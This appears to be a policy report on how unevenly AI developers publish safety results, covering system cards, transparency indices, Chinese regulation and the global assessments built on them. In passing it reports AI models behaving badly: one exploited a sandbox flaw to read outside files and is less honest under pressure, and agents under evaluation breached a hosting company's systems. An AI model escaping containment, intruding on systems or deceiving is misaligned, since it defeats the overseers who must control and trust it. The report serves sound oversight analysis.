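# Uneven safety disclosure by AI developers and how it skews global assessments

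## What AI developers publish about safety, and who relies on it

Safety disclosure is anything an AI developer makes public about the risks, safety tests or safeguards of its models. A few developers, mostly American, publish very long documents about their major models, while many Chinese, European and smaller developers, and some American ones, publish little. Governments can get the substance of these disclosures second-hand from global assessments, which are reports that summarise the evidence on AI capabilities and risks for many countries. These assessments are based largely on public information, so what individual companies publish can shape what governments in other countries believe about AI.

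### System cards, safety frameworks and tests

A system card (some companies write "model card") is a document that a developer publishes about one model or product, with test results, known risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while only users Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which blocks fewer. The card spends a few pages on training data and procedure, then has chapters on catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's safety when it carries out tasks on a computer by itself, its alignment, its possible welfare and its ordinary abilities. The longest chapter, at nearly fifty pages, is on alignment, which is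 roughly the question of whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

Some of the content is unflattering. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. In a test by an outside partner, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it.

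The thresholds in a card come from a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to regularly testing its models against catastrophic-risk thresholds and publishing the findings. Two of the thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it adds protections, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time and security against theft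 of the model's parameters. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports that cover all its models together, most recently in August 2026. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

To find out whether a model has crossed such a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. For much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. Experts in fields such as virology and chemical and biological defence worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model. They then scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight on a par with a world-leading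 expert). The biology experts' median score was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. The chemists disagreed. Two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0.

Other tests are automated. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long exercises in planning how to obtain a pathogen, above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening at gene-synthesis companies, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten target pathogens. Anthropic intends to retire that test because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in a laboratory.

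No formula converts these numbers into a verdict, but Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities and does not have CB-2 ones. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. When Anthropic released the next version in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the same step in the new card. He wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the scores had risen and Anthropic had decided they had not risen enough, but readers could not tell what score would have been enough. He still agreed with the CB-2 decision. Outsiders can debate these decisions in detail only because Anthropic published its results as well as its verdict.

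Anthropic ran most of the tests in the September card in-house. Third parties such as government bodies and academic groups also run tests, but they can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes one such test of an OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early variant, with its external filters off, rarely refused the requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

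### The frontier at the end of 2026

A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. OpenAI's card is structured much like Anthropic's, with sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the model's ability to speed up AI development. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. These ratings are OpenAI's own, so its "High" cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's "CB-1".

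Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the leading American systems. That is a real gap in such a fast-moving field, but the best Chinese models can do roughly what the leading American ones could do earlier in the year, when the leading American developers were already publishing long accounts of the risks. The Chinese companies therefore count as frontier developers under any definition that includes those near the frontier.

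### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is the more detailed of the two main global assessments of these risks. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the series. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the government's AI Security Institute houses a secretariat for it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities, think tanks and research groups. The team had full discretion over the content.

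An Expert Advisory Panel gives technical feedback on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a summary of the report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the panel's members. The report's own list also has 29 countries, including China but not the United States.

Although the American government stayed off the panel, researchers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton helped to write the report, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the 18 industry reviewers who commented on the draft. China's government nominated a panel member, and two professors at Tsinghua University served as senior advisers, but none of the large Chinese model developers was among the industry reviewers. Their absence probably weakens the report more than the American government's does, because the report depends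 on knowing what happens inside companies.

Bengio and colleagues call their work "a synthesis of the existing research" and did not test models themselves. Two of the developments they put at the front of the report show how much such a synthesis can depend on companies' own accounts. First, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Second, criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, for which the report cites security analyses by AI companies. Both may well be true of the industry at large, but the evidence comes from companies that looked for these problems and disclosed what they found.

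The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, but governments treat it as an input to policy. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents it as scientific information for policymaking on its *International AI safety report 2026* page. Members of the report's advisory panel are to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel, last updated in July 2025.

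### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China in favour. Members serve in a personal capacity, for three years according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Despite the US vote, the members listed in the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) include Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer from the United States, as well as Haitao Song and Jian Wang from China.

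The panel is mandated to produce annual reports on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, with shorter thematic briefs in between. These must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. By December 2026 the panel had published its preliminary report and at least two briefs, and it plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report came out on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains it covers, which range from the economy to human rights and child safety. The second edition of the Safety Report, by contrast, was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the UN's work.

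The first brief, announced by the panel in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is closer to the concerns of the Safety Report. It covers a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. The UN Innovation Network's November page *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes a later brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. That brief found that safety protections can be easier to get around in some languages with little training data.

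Some of the same people worked on both assessments, which is unsurprising in a small field. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, and at least two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. When the two assessments agree, that therefore amounts to somewhat less than two independent confirmations, especially where both rely on the same company documents.

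### From a test to an assessment

Evidence about a dangerous capability is usually selected and summarised several times before a government reads about it. A developer chooses which risk to test for, which version of the model to use and what score would count as worrying. After running the test, it decides whether to publish all, some or none of the results. Researchers cite what is public, and assessments summarise both that research and the companies' own documents.

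The decision to publish is the hardest step to see from outside. When a developer withholds a result, researchers have nothing to cite and usually cannot tell whether the developer found something alarming, found nothing or never ran the test. Later work therefore concentrates on the companies that do publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examines how transparent and verifiable system cards are. It compares Anthropic's card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Such a comparison cannot include a developer that has no card. Developers also depend on each other's disclosure. Anthropic takes most of its figures for rival models from the rivals' published results or from public leaderboards.

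Even if an assessment is carefully worded, "several developers reported" can easily become "AI developers find" by the time the evidence reaches a ministry. The broader claim may be right, but somebody has to check whether it holds for companies that reported nothing. That depends partly on coverage, the share of frontier developers or models for which an assessment has evidence on a given question, and partly on whether the companies that reported nothing resemble the ones that publish. Outside tests can fill some of the gaps, most easily for open-weight models, which testers can download without asking permission.

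Uneven disclosure raises two questions. The first is whether a global assessment describes all frontier developers or mainly those that publish. The second is whether openness puts developers at a disadvantage, for instance when a frank system card leads to bad press that a less open competitor avoids. If it does, developers have a reason to publish less, and the next assessment will have less evidence to draw on.

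## How much disclosure differs between developers and countries

No one appears to have measured safety disclosure across all frontier AI developers with a single method. Four recent studies each cover part of it: a count of Chinese model releases, two scorecards of company transparency, and a survey of the documents that come with open-weight models. They suggest that the leading American developers publish far more about dangerous capabilities than the Chinese ones do. But the differences among American companies are also very large, and the two scorecards rate one of them, xAI, which makes the Grok models, very differently.

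### Safety results for Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were four large technology companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) and five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, now called Z.ai). According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine releases (1.1%) had a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

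SemiAnalysis accepted only specific results tied to a particular version of a model, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study. The results could concern harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement about a company's commitment to safety would not qualify. That seems the right rule for global assessments, because they can cite test results but can make little use of promises. But the rule measures only what companies publish, and they may well have tested many of these models in private.

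Thirteen releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, and neither account of the study explains why. Perhaps their developers published something about safety but no result for that version.

Antipov reports that results for 16 releases appeared after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349, which leaves six of the 31 with unclear timing. A six-week delay matters little to an annual assessment but more to people deciding whether to use the model, many of whom will already have downloaded it if it is open-weight. After 349 days, the developer has probably replaced the model.

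The nine documents published by launch also contained little about the most serious risks. Four described how safely the model behaves, and three included tests of its capabilities in cyberattacks or biology. The one for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of those capabilities. Anthropic's system cards contain whole chapters of such tests, but only three of the 857 releases came with any at launch.

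Antipov considers reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the most noticeable gap because 93% of them have no published result. The figure for all releases is 96%, so Chinese developers have apparently published slightly more about their reasoning models than about the rest. Still, publishing results for only 7% of reasoning models is very low, given that this type of model is advancing fastest.

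All these percentages depend on what counts as a release. Developers often publish a model in several sizes, and a total of 857 releases from nine companies probably includes many such variants. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, 96 of which belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Suppose a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest. If every size counts as a separate release, the developer's disclosure rate is one in eight, even though it has published tests of the version most likely to be dangerous.

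As a rough check, suppose that nine in ten of the 826 releases without a result were minor variants that needed no tests of their own, and that none of the 31 releases with a result was a minor variant. Excluding those variants would raise the share with a published result from 3.6% to about 27%, and the share with one at launch from 1.1% to about 8%. These rates are still low, even under a deliberately generous assumption. The finding that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results therefore looks solid, but 3.6% may be far too low an estimate for the models that matter most.

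The long time span also lowers the rate, because the count starts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when hardly any developer in any country published tests of this kind. A count of each company's most capable models since the start of 2025 would be smaller and much more informative.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, and no one seems to have published the same count for American developers, so the size of the national gap on this measure is unknown. Google and Meta also release open-weight models in several sizes, and if each size counted as a release, many American releases would lack a matching safety result. Anthropic would presumably do very well and Meta less so. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the Chinese figure of 3.6% with an assumed American figure of 100%.

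A count of published results also misses some Chinese testing. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, describes the work of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". In its tests more generally, CAICT has identified high risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of the results it reports, so readers may not learn which company should fix the problems.

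### Thirteen companies on one scale

The best-known comparison across countries is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 of the 23 companies contacted on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it. One indicator covers nearly the same question that SemiAnalysis asked, which is whether the developer tested the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at the time.

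The researchers asked all 13 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers wrote the other six reports from public information, using an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. The table gives all 13 scores, with the change since 2024 for the nine companies that also appeared in that edition.

| Company | Country | Score, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report |
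|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 | up | company |
| Writer | United States | 72 | up | company |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | down by less than 10 | company |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | −5 | researchers |
| Google | United States | 41 | −6 | company |
| Amazon | United States | 39 | −2 | company |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | −14 | company |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | new | researchers |
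| Meta | United States | 31 | −29 | company |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | new | researchers |
| Mistral | France | 18 | −37 | researchers |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 | new | researchers |
| xAI | United States | 14 | new | researchers |

The three top-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, and none trains frontier models. IBM's 95 is the Index's highest score ever, and IBM disclosed six things that no other company did. Every frontier developer scored below 50. Anthropic leads that group and earned almost every disclosure point that OpenAI did. OpenAI's 35 is closer to DeepSeek's 32 than to Anthropic's 46, though the length of their safety documents would suggest otherwise.

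The Index measures transparency in general, and safety is a small part of it. Ten of the 100 indicators are about risks and the measures against them, and a handful of others are relevant, such as whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. A company could publish all its dangerous-capability evaluations and still score under 50 if it did not disclose its training data, energy use and customer statistics. IBM's score of 95 does not mean that it has published a thorough investigation of whether its models could help someone build a weapon. The ranking is therefore a weak guide for a global assessment of severe risks like the one in the Safety Report.

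The researchers did assess the quality of the safety evidence, and they criticized nearly every company. Most companies disclosed some tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties evaluate the model before release. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a good result reflects ability or memorized answers.

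The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the Index changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been 49.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM and Writer improved under the same stricter indicators. Meta had the highest score of any company in the first edition, and its score fell even though it submitted its own report for the third.

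### Companies that wrote their own reports

The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. That gap is about four times the gap between American and non-American companies, and it complicates every comparison in the table.

A company can disclose new information when it fills in the report. In 2024, when every company in the Index submitted one, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Researchers working from public sources can find only what is already public, and they may miss some of it. The scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba are therefore probably a little low compared with those of Google or Amazon, which had a chance to disclose more.

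On the other hand, companies that care about transparency are more likely to submit a report in the first place, so the missing report is partly a symptom. Anthropic and Mistral make a useful pair here. Both submitted reports in 2024, and neither did in 2025. Anthropic lost five points and still beat Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all of which had submitted. Mistral lost 37. Anthropic had evidently put most of the relevant information in public already and Mistral had not. (The higher bar for some indicators may have hurt Mistral as well.)

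According to Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The refusals were not limited to one country: three of the six companies without their own report are American, two are Chinese and one is French. The Index scores only two of the nine frontier Chinese developers in the SemiAnalysis count, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

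### Why xAI can be near the top and at the bottom

A second scorecard rates some of the same companies very differently. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models and averaged the scores by developer. xAI, which ties for last place in the Index with 14 out of 100, averaged about 80%, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta was also in the leading group, despite scoring 31 in the Index. Most developers averaged below 60%.

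The Atlas and the Index differ mainly in their weights. In the Atlas, safety evaluations make up 25% of the score and critical risks, such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, another 20%. Training data counts for 15%, and hardware, software and energy use for 5%, so a developer could disclose nothing about its data and hardware and still reach 80%. The same omissions would lower its score far more in the Index, where about a third of the points are for what goes into the model. Mamirov and colleagues describe xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, with some information on data and training. A company whose safety card is reasonable but says little about its business or resources would do well in the Atlas and badly in the Index, and that seems to be roughly xAI's position.

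The scoring methods also differ. For the Atlas, software searched the web for documentation on each topic, three language models labelled what it found "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label decided the score. The exercise cost less than $3, and anyone could repeat it every month without asking the companies for anything. But a detailed account of a poor test can earn the same label as a detailed account of a good one. The paper also describes its framework inconsistently, as having 23 subsections when its table lists 36.

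The Atlas covers more of the topics relevant to who discloses safety information, but the Index is more careful. It would be unwise to conclude from xAI's 80% in the Atlas that its safety testing is on a par with Anthropic's, or from its 14 in the Index that it publishes nothing on safety. The second mistake is probably more tempting because the Index is better known.

The Atlas is more persuasive on which topics developers neglect, because that comparison does not depend on the ranking of companies. The largest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour. Each of the 50 models could lose up to four points for missing documentation on deception, and together they lost 148 of a possible 200. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 116 of 200 on child safety. Deception is a central concern in research on loss of control, so an assessment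 of that risk has to rely on the few developers that document tests for deception.

### Open weights without safety results

DeepSeek and Alibaba score 32 and 26 in the Index even though both let anyone download their models. These scores can seem unfair because a company that releases its model appears more open than one that keeps its model on its own servers and publishes a PDF.

Someone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it, examine its internals and train it further, but cannot learn from them which dangers the developer tested for, what it found or why it decided that release was acceptable. To find out whether the model helps with planning a biological attack, they have to run the tests themselves, which for the hardest questions means recruiting experts like the virologists and chemists who worked with Anthropic's Mythos. By the time they have an answer, other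 people have copies that the developer cannot recall.

Developers that release their model weights seem to disclose more on average. In the Index, the five developers of open-weight flagship models averaged 50 out of 100, compared with 35 for the eight developers of closed ones, and releasing the weights earns only one point. IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open-weight average with a mean score of 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, have much more influential models and averaged 30, which is below the average for closed developers.

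The documents that accompany open-weight models do not make up for this. On Hugging Face, a model card is usually a web page attached to the model, and it can range from a paragraph to a full report. Chae and colleagues analysed the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. All but two models had a card, and 376 of the cards (75%) included something specific to safety. Only 106 (21%) referred to an acceptable-use policy.

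The 75% and SemiAnalysis's 3.6% measure very different things. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related keywords, so a card that warns that the model "may generate harmful content" counts even if no test backs up the warning. The researchers criticize such disclaimers for leaving out what the developer tested and when the safeguards fail. Mamirov and colleagues similarly found that about 65% of the 100 Hugging Face cards they sampled mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture and performance.

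Model cards also tend to omit where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a model partly on the outputs of another company's model, a practice called distillation, and the new model can pick up the older one's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. If the card does not mention this, users cannot tell whether the developer deliberately made the model safe or the model inherited some cautious behaviour.

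Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because the Qwen cards and licences do not refer to it. Including it would have nearly doubled the share of models with a policy, from 21% to about 40%. Their decision is defensible, because a rule that users never see is unlikely to restrain them. The sample also includes old and small models, such as Meta's OPT series, so it reflects the models people download more than the most advanced ones.

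A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords and Qwen cards relatively few, while cards for DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's open-weight models ranged from sparse to fairly extensive.

### How far the divide is national

Differences in general transparency are mostly within countries. The nine American companies in the Index averaged 43 and the four others about 36, but the American scores range from 14 to 95. Whether a company is American accounts for only about 2% of the variation among the 13 scores. The American lead also depends on IBM and Writer. The other seven American companies averaged 31, and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. Mistral, the only European Union company in the table, scored below both Chinese companies. With so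 few companies, these averages don't deserve much weight, but they don't support the idea that Western companies are more open than Chinese ones.

The national gap does look real for dangerous-capability evaluations. It shows up in a simple count of documents, which doesn't depend on how model sizes are counted. Nine Chinese developers produced three launch documents with tests of cyber or biological capabilities in almost six years. Between 1 September and 17 November 2026, Anthropic published two such documents and OpenAI published one, all of them system cards far more detailed than a typical model card.

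Even so, disclosure also varies within each country, so readers can make a better guess about a model's documentation if they know which company made it than if they know only the country. In the United States, only a small group of companies regularly publish long accounts of dangerous capabilities. The image-generation company Midjourney is at the bottom of the Index, and Meta's score has halved. In China, Zhipu came closer to such an evaluation with GLM-5.3 than the other eight developers did with any of their models.

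## Why some developers publish and others do not

Chinese law requires developers to test their models before offering them to the Chinese public, but they test mainly for forbidden content and send the results to a regulator. The law therefore explains part of the gap in published results. Voluntary promises, staffing, commercial incentives and beliefs about which risks matter probably explain more of it, and several of these factors also apply to Western companies that publish little.

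The reason for a company's silence affects what an assessor can infer from it. A company that fears bad publicity may have tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons and kept the results to itself, while one that considers that threat remote has probably not run the test.

### What Chinese law requires

The main Chinese rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They require any company whose service could sway public opinion (in practice, any general-purpose chatbot) to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

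TC260, a standards committee that the CAC supervises, set out in 2024 what the assessment should cover. Its document lists 31 risks in five groups: political and other illegal content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer checks samples of its training data for illegal material and tests the model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

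Political content matters most in practice. Chinese regulators require models to reflect "socialist values" before release, according to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. The article describes a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Huawei helped develop and presented as safety-focused. Huawei's main claim was that the model almost always prevented discussion of politically sensitive topics, which is probably not what an American reader would expect "safety-focused" to mean.

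The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, but not the assessments. Most large Chinese chatbots have therefore undergone safety tests, but outsiders cannot read the results. If the CAC released every file, global assessors would learn a lot about censorship and discrimination but probably little about cyberattacks or pathogens. SemiAnalysis found that no Chinese rule requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

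The duty to file is also limited to services for the public in China. A Chinese company that uploads a model's weights to an international site but runs no chatbot in China may have nothing to file, although most large Chinese developers do run one.

### Framework 3.0

Chinese regulators have been paying more attention to severe risks, mainly through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first issued in September 2024 and has updated every year since. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI policy. The framework is guidance, so it is much quicker to revise than a law and much easier for a company to ignore.

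The 2025 version, Framework 2.0, already raised the possibility of AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and acquiring outside resources to copy itself, according to *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* by Ollie Chang and Jingyue Hsiao of DIGITIMES Asia. Its remedies were less substantial than its warnings. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, welcomed the framework's warning that criminals could misuse open-source models, but found fault with its proposed countermeasure, which amounted to a call for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

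Framework 3.0 followed in September 2026. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that it recognises both loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. Developers now know that their regulator takes these risks seriously, which could lead more of them to test for the risks. That recognition does not oblige them to publish what they find.

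### Public documents in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some developers to publish safety information. It applies in full to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may leave out trade secrets and some other sensitive information.

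The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly resembles the Chinese arrangement. Developers that sign it send their full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The main difference from China is that the European reports must cover severe risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

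The Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which fits its record of documenting safety while disclosing little about its data or resources. Mistral signed, so its low 2025 score for public transparency may be a poor guide to what it now gives European regulators.

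These laws cannot explain why the American lead in disclosure began. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. But the law can make it harder for the largest companies to stop publishing, which could matter a great deal because many of them have become less transparent in other respects.

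### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and to plan what it would do if a model reached that point. They also promised to tell the public how they carried this out, except where doing so would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information.

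Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. He does not think the other companies' absence necessarily shows a lack of interest.

Evidence on which companies kept the promise is patchy. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the signatories' safety policies were due by February 2025 and many companies published one, but the quality varied widely. This roughly matches the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, though some may not be Seoul signatories. Companies can also weaken a framework while still keeping the promise to have one. Longterm Wiki notes that OpenAI removed a provision from its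 framework in April 2025 without listing the change in the document's revision history.

Signing did not guarantee wider openness either. Meta and Mistral both signed, and their scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index then fell steeply.

### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also gives the figure of 17. The commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) says signatories should set up safety and risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure,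 become more transparent and support safety research.

Singer compared the two texts and found them similar, in places word for word. Both include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and openness about frontier models' capabilities and limits. The Chinese text has more on data security and a specific line on open-source projects. The Seoul text focuses on red lines for dangerous capabilities and the steps a company will take if it reaches them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to Chinese officials, who wanted to show that they were embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

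This difference probably affects disclosure more than the shared language does. Once a company has published a threshold for biological weapons, people will ask at every release whether the new model has crossed it, and the company needs some kind of answer. A company that has promised only "rigorous testing" can test in private and publish a general description of its process.

In July 2025, seven months after signing the pledge, DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed how they had implemented it. Yet SemiAnalysis could find specific safety results for very few of the 857 releases it examined. The companies may well have done the testing they describe, but a description of a testing process doesn't provide results that an assessment can cite.

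Zhipu is the exception. It signed at Seoul, and its published tests of GLM-5.3 later stood out among the nine companies. It also released that model in stages, according to a headline in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. The Seoul commitments may have prompted this, or Zhipu may already have been comfortable with foreign scrutiny, which makes a company more likely both to sign such a document and to publish its results. One company is not enough to separate the two explanations.

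The Chinese safety pledge is voluntary, but it may lead to binding rules. Singer points out that working groups of the same alliance drafted an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens with the safety pledge, Chinese developers could be required within a few years to test for severe risks. It is unclear whether they would also have to publish the results, since the existing filing system works without publication.

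### Staff, money and the pace of releases

Dangerous-capability evaluations take time and scarce expertise. Anthropic used virologists and chemical-defence experts for its September card, and SecureBio needed 18 days to report on the biological risks of one OpenAI model. The nine Chinese developers averaged about 17 releases a year each, or one every three weeks. Even if many of those were minor variants, a company releasing models that often must keep a standing team for such tests or delay some launches.

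When a small developer has not published a test result, the most likely explanation is that it did not run the test. This applies to small Western companies as much as to Chinese start-ups. SB 53 also allows for cost by exempting developers below its revenue threshold from publishing a summary of catastrophic risks.

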